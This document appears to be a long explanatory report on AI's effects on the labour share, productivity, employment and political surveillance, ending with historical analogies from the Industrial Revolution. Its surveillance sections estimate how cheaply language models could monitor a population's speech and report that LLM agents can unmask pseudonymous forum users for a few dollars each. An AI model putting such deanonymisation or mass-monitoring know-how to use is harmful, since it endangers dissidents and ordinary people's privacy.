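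In *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), four researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined whether the decline since the pandemic differs from earlier ones, first by comparing it with past business cycles. Before 2000, the labour share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the dotcom recession and the 2008 financial crisis, it fell more steeply and never really recovered. After the pandemic it jumped, fell modestly and then flattened out, which looks more like the pre-2000 pattern. If that pattern holds, a long enough expansion would reverse some of the decline.

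Figures published since the post appeared in June fit it less well. In the bureau's November data, the share fell by 1.5 points in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, rather than staying flat. Barr also called the past year's decline particularly steep.

The researchers then split the decline into shifts between industries and changes within them. Suppose hospitals produce half of an economy's output and pay 70% of its value to staff, while factories produce the other half and pay 40%. The labour share is 55%. If factories grow to 60% of output, the shift between industries lowers the labour share to 52%, even though no employer has changed the share it pays to staff. A change within industries can have the same effect. If hospitals and factories stay the same size but each pays staff three percentage points less of its output, the labour share also falls to 52%.

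The New York Fed found that the decline between 2019 and 2024 came entirely from changes within industries, as did the declines around the previous two recessions. It concluded that the same forces were at work as before and saw little evidence that this episode would turn out differently.

It would be natural to infer that AI companies had nothing to do with it, but the method can't support that.

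The calculation uses fourteen broad sectors, so it misses shifts between firms in the same sector. Suppose two firms of equal size make up an industry, and one pays 60% of its output to staff while the other pays 30%. If the second firm grows to two thirds of the industry, the industry's labour share falls from 45% to 40%, and the New York Fed's method would count that fall as a change within the industry. The calculation also leaves out benefits and stops in 2024, before much of the boom in AI investment.

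### Market power, trade, unions and AI

Barr named three explanations researchers have given for the long decline in labour's share: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. A company with few competitors can charge more than its costs, and the extra revenue goes to its owners. When unions are weak, workers get less of what their employer earns. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, adds globalisation. If a manufacturer moves assembly abroad but keeps design and patents at home, the work that used the most labour no longer counts towards American output.

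These causes are hard to separate, since a firm that can automate or move abroad also has more bargaining power over pay. But all of them were present long before 2022, so they are more likely than AI to explain the fall in labour's share since 2000. They are a weaker explanation for why the share has fallen so quickly in the past two years.

Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. Phillips also quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that returns on capital are unusually high and moved to a higher level around the pandemic. The timing is evidence against AI as the cause, because the change came before most firms had used a chatbot.

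AI companies could lower the labour share without replacing workers or cutting anyone's pay. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 54. A chip designer then adds 2 to output and pays 0.2 of that to its staff. The labour share falls from 54% to 53.1% (54.2 out of 102). That drop of 0.9 percentage points is about the size of the past year's fall. In American business today, an extra 2% of output would be about $500 billion a year.

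Corporate profits have grown on that scale. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that they rose by $74.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $400.9 billion in the second, both at annual rates. But these totals cover every company, including oil producers. AI firms' profits could explain the whole fall only if they made up most of the increase.

AI companies' reports may also overstate their profits. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a February speech, Barr points out that companies used to write off computer chips over three years, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five or more. Over five years, a company that buys $90 billion of chips reports a yearly cost of $18 billion instead of $30 billion. The national accounts use their own estimates of wear, so the change distorts company reports more than the official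 totals.

Profits at AI firms might not last if competition makes AI cheap. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr writes that AI could become a commodity that small businesses use as easily as large ones. But a few AI companies could also end up with most of the returns, because bigger ones have more data and computing power and can use their own models to develop better ones.

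### Productivity before and after chatbots

Output per hour in American business has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, and the same as the average since 1947. If the slower pace had continued, workers would now produce about 5% less per hour.

Productivity growth has returned to normal after a poor decade. The economy grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, far below the 13% or 30% growth in some of the models.

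The improvement also started too early for AI to have caused it. Barr dates it to the pandemic, when employers who couldn't find staff invested in labour-saving equipment and people started an unusually large number of businesses. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise told Roytburg that the gains largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic and capital spending.

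Daco's "ordinary automation" can't mainly be robots on assembly lines. On the bureau's indexes, productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was only 0.6% higher than in 2017 in manufacturing, but 21.9% higher in nonfarm business as a whole. The bureau warns that the two figures aren't strictly comparable because it measures manufacturing output differently, but the gap is very large. Most of the gains must have come from services and other work outside factories, which is also where people use chatbots.

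AI could already be contributing to productivity growth. If people who use it accounted for 30% of working hours, and it made those hours 5% more productive, output per hour would rise by 1.5% in total, or half a percentage point a year over three years. That would be a large effect by historical standards, but it would be hard to see in data that move this much. In November, for example, the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth in a single quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

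AI could also be raising growth without the effect being visible in the figures. Barr notes that the benefits of older inventions fade, so an economy may need new ones just to keep growing at its usual rate. Growth of 2.2% could mean that AI has added nothing, or that growth would have slipped to 1.7% without it. To tell which, economists would need to know how the American economy would have grown since 2022 without AI.

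### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise output when companies build data centres and when people use AI to get more done. Official statistics don't report these two effects separately. Data-centre construction has been important in some places. According to Roytburg, a manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres.

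Spending on data centres raises American output by much less than the amount spent, because much of the money goes on imported servers. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, were about $50 billion a year until 2023 but had reached an annual pace of $450 billion by summer 2026. An imported server is added to gross domestic product (GDP) as investment and subtracted as an import, so the two cancel out. If a company spends $100 million on foreign servers and $30 million on American builders and electricians, GDP rises by $30 million.

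The $400 billion increase is about 1.2% of American GDP. Counting all AI investment as growth would overstate growth over three years by roughly that much, a large error in an economy that grows by about 2% a year. The servers add to American output only later, when somebody uses them to produce something of value.

Most firms have not got far with AI. In a Census Bureau survey from December 2025, 17% of businesses said they used it, as did about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. McKinsey surveyed mostly large firms and found that 88% used AI, but most of those firms were still experimenting. Barr, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compares this to the slow spread of electricity. Studies of manufacturers find that productivity falls at first when a firm adopts a new technology, because staff have to learn it and managers have to reorganise the work. If AI follows that path, the early figures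 would understate its eventual effect.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists who look for AI's effect on jobs usually rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. They then compare employment in more exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, which serve as a comparison group that economy-wide statistics lack.

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied employment using records from ADP, a payroll company. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but not in those with low exposure. Exposure made little difference among older workers. In the first version of their paper, they estimated a relative decline of 13% for people aged 22 to 25.

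Brookings, a think tank in Washington, reviewed this research and called the evidence inconclusive. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found in 2026 that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Morgan Frank and colleagues reached similar results. Higher interest rates could greatly reduce demand for programmers regardless of what AI can do, because technology companies often depend on investors who will wait years for a profit, and investors become less patient when they can earn more interest elsewhere.

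Over-hiring would have much the same effect. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic later needed fewer new ones, and the easiest way to shrink is to stop recruiting beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which controls for problems that affect a whole firm equally, but not for those that affect only the software department.

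The decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, but AI may have helped to continue it. A better test would be whether the gap between beginners in jobs exposed to AI and beginners in other jobs closes once borrowing is cheaper and firms no longer have extra staff. If the gap keeps growing, AI becomes the more likely explanation.

In 2025, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag got a more reassuring result from a public survey of households. Unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations than among others, and this mostly held whichever measure of exposure they used. But the sample was too small for them to look closely at narrow age groups. Unemployment figures by occupation also rely on people's previous jobs, so a graduate who has never found work as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Both studies could be right if AI has made it harder to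 get a first job but hasn't put many people out of work.

Newer work mostly fits that reading. In July 2026 Barr said there was little evidence of job losses across the economy, citing a survey of company executives and a Federal Reserve study of job advertisements. He also cited research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic as some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger workers in some sectors, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

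Experiments usually find that AI helps beginners most, so it may seem odd that they also suffer most. In one experiment that Barr describes, professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with AI, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. But an employer who sees that result could either hire a beginner, who now does nearly as well as an expert, or let the expert use AI for the tasks that beginners used to do. The experiments measure how well people work once hired, so they don't show which option employers choose.

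Even a temporary effect could do lasting damage, because people who start their careers in a weak job market tend to earn less for years afterwards. The American job market was weak for all newcomers in early 2026, with few layoffs but hardly any new jobs.

### Danish records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data than most of the American researchers. In 2023 and 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared, without having to guess from job titles who used AI.

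"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no effect on pay or hours. The paper's first version, from 2025, ruled out an average effect of more than 1% in either direction. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

That is good news about jobs, but not necessarily about the labour share. If workers produce 3% more for the same pay, a labour share of 53% falls to 51.5%. If they spend the saved time on longer breaks, output and the share don't change. The study can't show which happened across the economy. Danish pay also depends heavily on collective agreements, which adjust slowly. And the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 could do much less on their own than the systems firms can buy now.

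A study of American firms by Menaka Hampole and colleagues suggests why job losses might stay small. AI replaced labour in particular tasks, but workers moved to other tasks that AI had made more valuable, and firms that became more productive hired elsewhere. The task models predict this pattern for the early stages of automation.

### More code than software

Experiments on single tasks often find large productivity gains from AI, but productivity in the whole economy has hardly changed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied what happens to such gains in software, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

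Somebody has to decide what a program should do, check the code, fix what breaks and persuade people to use the result. Writing code faster doesn't speed up these weak links. If the steps follow one another and coding took up a little over a third of the total time, making coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) would increase releases by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would increase them by only 56%.

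That calculation treats all the extra code as useful, which is doubtful. Some of it may be throwaway experiments or longer versions of what programmers would have written anyway. The calculation also assumes that the other steps stay just as slow. If AI learns to review and test code reliably, releases could catch up quickly, and the 30% figure would have applied for only a year or two.

Downloads are more tightly limited, because people have only so much time to try new software. A second app that does the same job as the first adds little, even if it was cheap to make. The same may be true of reports, advertisements and legal letters.

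### Effects that the data can miss

Comparisons between occupations measure relative effects, so they can overstate or understate AI's effect on total employment. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations have 1,000 jobs each, and 50 people move from the first group to the second. The exposed group then has about 10% fewer jobs than the other, although nobody is out of work. If AI instead eliminated 50 jobs in each group, for instance because programmers lost their jobs and stopped going to restaurants, the comparison would show no effect.

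The rankings of exposure to AI are uncertain too. Brookings notes that several kinds of office work rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. A study's results can therefore depend on which ranking it uses.

Companies' statements about their own layoffs are even weaker evidence. Investors like to hear that a firm is using AI, so a chief executive has good reason to blame AI for job cuts actually caused by overhiring. A company that fears a public backlash may instead keep quiet about the staff it has replaced with AI.

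Brookings also found that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after office computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. The pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release. These findings make it unlikely that a large upheaval in jobs has gone unnoticed so far.

Pay and jobs figures are much less informative about the next few years. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, so until then statisticians would report rising pay and healthy employment.

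## Surveillance in use: costs, purchases and effects on protest

A government that wants to know what its citizens are planning has to collect data, identify the people in it, interpret what they say and do, and act on what it learns. AI has made it much cheaper to identify people and interpret their behaviour, but has done less to lower the cost of collecting data and acting on it.

Collecting data still takes cameras, cables and people to install them, though phones and social media now record a great deal without any request from officials. Acting on the data usually takes police officers. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police ministry began in 1998. Hotels, internet cafés and railway stations scanned identity cards, and a database listed people whom the police considered a threat to stability. If a blacklisted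 petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police automatically, but officers still had to go and stop the traveller.

Software can sometimes enforce restrictions as well as monitor people. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). This kind of enforcement doesn't require arrests, but it works only where people need digital permission to go about their lives.

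### Reading everything a person says

This example uses invented quantities to show roughly how far the cost has fallen. Suppose a government wants to follow everything a person says, hears and writes, and that this comes to 20,000 words a day. At 150 words a minute, a human listener would need 811 hours a year, which would cost about $12,000 at $15 an hour. A language model would have to read 7.3 million words a year, or roughly 10 million tokens (the pieces of words it processes). That would cost about $1 at ten cents per million tokens, about what developers charged for their smallest models in 2025.

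Other work then accounts for most of the cost. The table assumes that transcribing speech costs ten cents an hour, that the software wrongly flags 1% of people each month, and that an analyst spends two hours checking each of them.

| Work | Yearly cost per person | Yearly cost for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | $12,000 | $120 billion |
| Model reading the text | $1 | $10 million |
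| Turning speech into text | $81 | $810 million |
| Analysts checking false alarms | $3.60 | $36 million |

Monitoring everyone with human listeners would take 60% of the output of the hypothetical country in the earlier examples, which no ruler could afford. Using a cheap AI model to read typed messages would cost less than $5 a person, including the analysts. These estimates exclude the cost of the equipment that captures the words and of making arrests. A cheap model would miss irony, dialect and code words, but a better one at ten times the price could still read everything for $10 a person.

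### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who criticise a government or an employer online often rely on a pseudonym for protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the details that directly identified each user, then asked an AI agent who the user was. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt, which might have taken a human investigator hours, cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

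These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that they were much easier to identify than most people who use pseudonyms. In two smaller groups from Reddit, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of people, and in the worse of the two, more than a quarter of the names it gave were wrong. It also seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

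A government can reduce wrong accusations by acting only on confident matches. In a separate test that linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, a stricter system found 45% of the account holders, and 99% of the matches it made were right. An older method without language models found 0.1%. But every account in that test had a matching profile, whereas the police may search a database that doesn't contain the writer, in which case any name they get is wrong.

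The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but checking an ordinary person now costs a few dollars. Investigators used to keep such work for important targets.

### Police contracts and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether such technology reduces protest comes from facial recognition in China before chatbots. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms, and news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

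When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

The software's effect is hard to measure because police may buy it where they expect protests. Places with the most software may then also have the most unrest, even if the software works. Beraja and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using local weather, which affects whether unrest elsewhere in China is followed by unrest in a particular place. Police did not base their past purchases on the current quarter's weather, so the researchers could compare how prefectures with more and less police AI responded to weather that favours unrest.

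Having one standard deviation more AI (a typical difference) reduced the number of extra incidents that such weather brought by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the software had no clear effect, presumably because somebody still had to watch the footage.

The estimate is imprecise. With the most controls, the reduction is 28%, but the standard errors imply a range of about 2% to 54%. Nobody controls the weather, but police choose how much AI to buy, so the prefectures that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. Two checks reduce this concern. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

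The measure of unrest is a bigger concern. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. If surveillance also made people less willing to talk to reporters, reported unrest would fall more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

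A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the watching that police did, while people still handled what it found.

Within two years of its first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting. People who study structural risk worry about this kind of feedback loop, in which protest leads to purchases that pay for better products, which other governments can then buy.

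### More arrests, less spending on welfare

As in the model of concession and repression, Xu expects that a ruler who can identify committed opponents through surveillance will arrest them and spend less on the clinics and pensions that keep everyone else content.

Xu first compared about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005 with about 280 that finished later. Counties in the early group then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical method, while their spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly than elsewhere. Xu calculates that the shortfall in welfare, education and farming was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so governments weren't just moving money from those budgets to security. The education shortfall could easily be due to chance, but without it the total shortfall is still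 about 40% larger than the extra security spending.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Known political detentions rose by about 0.1 per county per year, or one more prisoner a year for every ten counties. The average was 0.13 per county, so this nearly doubled the rate.

The detention result is the more convincing of the two, because in the last and largest wave the trends in pilot and other counties were almost identical before the cameras arrived. However, the figures come from a list of known prisoners. The difference had also disappeared by 2017, and Xu suggests this may be because the police had already detained most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

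The spending results have more problems. Security budgets cover everything the local police pay for, so part of the increase may be the cost of running the new system. The ministry had given the early prefectures awards for excellent work, and their police may have been more zealous to begin with. Xu also uses harvests as a sign of government support for farmers. Counties with cameras produced 4.7% less grain than expected, but if they were urbanising faster, they would have grown less grain anyway. These counties had no fewer welfare centres or school pupils than expected.

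Together, the two studies suggest that cheaper surveillance doesn't necessarily save a government money. Police forces with AI hired fewer people, but counties with the Golden Shield spent more on security. A government may look for many more opponents when each one costs less to find.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Relative to the pattern in China's exports of other advanced technology, such as robots, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. American sales showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in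 years of unrest, as was also true of Chinese prefectures.

Democracies are also large customers. Among the 100 biggest economies, strong democracies signed an average of 18 deals each, while the others averaged between eight and nine. Many of the deals are for ordinary purposes, such as securing a bridge, so a count of deals doesn't measure repression.

Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported Chinese surveillance systems during unrest. In an article on interest.co.nz, the researchers say they think both the imports and the decline in fairness come from a government's effort to gain more control, and they don't interpret the decline as an effect of the technology. They found a similar but less certain pattern for American systems.

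### Why people still protest

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that better software will ever give autocrats secure control. Software that flags people readily leads the police to harass and anger many harmless citizens, while stricter software misses real opponents. Dissidents are so rare that most alerts will be false, as with lie detectors, and the analysts who check the alerts become a bottleneck. People also adapt by wearing masks, using code words or leaving their phones at home. Local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

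China had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems in November 2022, when crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against pandemic rules. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Iran installed cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

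These cases show that surveillance can't stop a protest that millions of people want to join. They don't show how many smaller protests it prevented, which is what the Chinese contract data measure. The bottleneck is also less serious than it sounds, because checking the 100,000 false alarms a month in the illustration above would take about 1,250 analysts, which a country of 10 million could easily afford. A harmless person who is jailed overnight is likely to resent the government, but one whose messages an analyst has read may never find out.

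Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people whom the police already suspect. That is often enough for the police to find protesters after a protest. The Chinese authorities went on to detain some of the people who had held up blank paper, even as they relaxed the Covid rules that had prompted the protests.

### Language models and deportations

Governments have begun to use language models for surveillance, though most of the evidence comes from companies that detected attempts to do so. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring posts about protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on other models, including one that anybody can download. That October, OpenAI reported that another user had asked for help planning a system to compare travel bookings with police records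 to track Uyghurs and other people labelled high-risk. OpenAI can see only its own users, so such reports are evidence of demand but provide little evidence of how much monitoring takes place.

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed in April 2025 to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help select people for deportation and track who had left the country. In July, Congress gave ICE about $45 billion for detention. The two sums cover different periods, but the gap shows that detaining people costs far more than sorting the information used to select them.

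### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

An AI company can also refuse to let a government use its models for surveillance. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused those terms on 26 February. In March Hegseth declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the full sequence.

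Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She wrote that national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

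The department's demand doesn't prove that it planned mass surveillance of Americans. But the rulings concerned retaliation and procurement, so they did not settle how much surveillance "any lawful use" would allow. MeriTalk reports that Lin also accepted that the department may choose its AI supplier freely. One company's refusal therefore protects people only if its competitors also refuse or the law forbids the use.

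### Claimed benefits

Supporters of these systems point to safer streets and better services. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, note that cities can use cameras and software to manage traffic, which shortens journeys and helps ambulances get through. The evidence on crime is fairly good but mostly concerns ordinary cameras. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The reduction was clearest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

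The evidence on terrorism is weaker, partly because governments keep successes secret. In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which could read classified files, examined the mass collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, but it found that a different programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, had been valuable. AI could make both kinds of programme more effective by finding patterns that analysts missed, though a search for terrorists would produce as many false alarms as a search for dissidents.

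### Legal limits in Europe and America

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing a terrorist attack or another threat to life, and locating people suspected of serious crimes. Police may still use facial recognition to search recordings afterwards, and the EU has postponed the rules for this to December 2027. The Act doesn't cover national security, so it leaves out the agencies with the most powerful tools.

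In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's right to privacy by using facial recognition without strict safeguards. Cameras in the Moscow metro had helped police identify him after he held a one-person demonstration. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling, so the decision matters mainly for governments that still obey the court.

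The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, though San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one. These legal gaps matter much more when a model can sort the records of millions of people for a few dollars each than they did when someone had to read through whatever the agency bought.

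### What purchase records miss

Most of what researchers know about the spread of surveillance comes from contracts and company announcements, which are incomplete for some of the places that matter most. *AI-tocracy* excludes contracts signed by provincial governments from its main analysis, which omits almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs. The export data include only deals that were made public, and give a price for only about 5% of them. Both data sets end by 2021, before chatbots were available for governments to buy.

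A contract also doesn't show whether a city ever switched the system on, or whether it used it only for traffic. The researchers identified Chinese AI contracts partly by looking for sellers that make facial-recognition software. Some of those firms mainly sell hardware, so a few of the contracts may be for ordinary equipment. Contract counts can also miss surveillance, because a police force that downloads a free model or orders a phone company to hand over its data may sign no contract.

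Falling prices make spending an even worse guide to the amount of surveillance. If the cost of following one person drops from $100 to $1, a government can watch ten times as many people while spending 90% less.

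## What earlier technologies did to pay, growth and political control

The figures on AI so far describe changes still under way. Earlier machines also changed pay, growth and political control, and historians can trace those changes from start to finish. But there are only a few such cases, and in all of them people still had work that machines couldn't do, which may not be true of advanced AI.

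### Sixty years of British wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared pay with output in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to about 60% by 1900.

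Allen explains both periods with the same mechanism. Suppose a village has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and each loom needs one weaver. An invention lets one weaver run two looms. Until somebody builds more looms, half the weavers are not needed, so wages stay low and the loom owners make large profits. The owners spend part of those profits on new looms, and once there are 200, everyone has work again and pay can rise with output.

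Britain's growing towns needed houses and streets as well as machines. Capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other (Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2 in 1810), so new technology did little without more capital. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s mainly because profits grew. When Allen simulated Britain without its population boom, the lag in wages nearly vanished, because there were fewer new workers to equip.

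Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020) calculates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker rose 38% between 1780 and 1840, less than Allen thought. Estimates of pay differ much more. Allen's 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's series. Gregory Clark used different prices and wages. *Unreal wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses payments to workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked.

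| Estimate of real pay | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 47% |

Pay rose about a third as much as output per worker on the lowest estimate, and more than output per worker on the highest. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates. When Allen used an earlier version of Clark's price index, he still found a pause in wage growth, but a smaller shift of income away from labour.

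Even if living standards did lag, labour's share of income may not have fallen much. Labour's share depends on the prices of what workers make rather than what they buy, and the price of cotton cloth, which British factories exported in large quantities, fell quickly. Crafts finds that between 1770 and 1840, pay rose by 27% relative to the cost of living but by 40% relative to the price of British output, close to the 44% rise in output per worker. On these figures, labour's share was 59% in 1840, compared with Allen's estimate of 49%. Profits did take a growing share of income, but mostly from landowners.

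This dispute affects arguments about AI. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, uses the British case to warn of what happens when workers lack bargaining power. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* calls that a misreading of history. The evidence for a large fall in labour's share is too weak to support the warning, but some workers certainly ended up much worse off.

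The best-known losers were the handloom weavers. The time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell from more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, whose number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830 as the power loom spread. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Pay rises and then collapses similarly in Korinek and Suh's model.

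The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he publicly took this back, probably because of what had happened to the weavers, and wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work that workers did.

For AI, why wages caught up matters more than the exact size of the lag. Allen attributes the catch-up to investment catching up with technology. Acemoglu and Johnson stress new tasks, which began to matter with the railways in the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. They also stress bargaining power, because the government had stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Crafts gives some evidence that new kinds of work came earlier, since the lower-middle-class share of families rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. These changes overlapped, so the wage figures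 can't show how much each contributed.

Allen's mechanism works only if new machines, such as looms, need workers to run them. If AI could run the machines and take on any new tasks, decades of investment would not bring wages back into line with output.

Political conditions today are also different, and partly more favourable to workers. Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, notes that British workers then had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state. O'Connor also thinks that wage series leave out much of what mattered to people, such as child labour, working hours and independence. A weaver who moved from a cottage to a factory might have earned the same and still been much worse off.

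### Two jumps in the growth rate

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. Since the Second World War it has doubled roughly every 15 years, according to Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*, which adds that Hanson's numbers rest on historians' educated guesses. Annual growth rose from 0.0003% to 0.08% and then to nearly 5%.

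The first jump multiplied the growth rate by nearly 300 and the second by 60. Another jump of either size would make the economy double in three weeks to three months. In 2000 Hanson wrote that, based on the historical record alone, we should expect very large changes within a century.

Others think growth accelerated more smoothly. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. A simple formula for this is

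g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is anything above 0, growth keeps speeding up until the formula gives infinite output at some date. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a researcher who fitted a version of this formula to world output since 10,000 BC reports a B of about 0.55. Each doubling of the economy would then raise the growth rate by about 46%. But after fitting the model only to data up to 1700, the researcher found that it gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it actually was in 1820. This is mild evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a separate jump.

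Garfinkel (2020) doubts that a single formula with a few stable constants could describe ten thousand years of economic history. If growth didn't follow a smooth curve, Garfinkel's best guess is that it was irregular within each era, with a rough ceiling on its rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is more favourable to the smooth curve, but calls the fit ambiguous.

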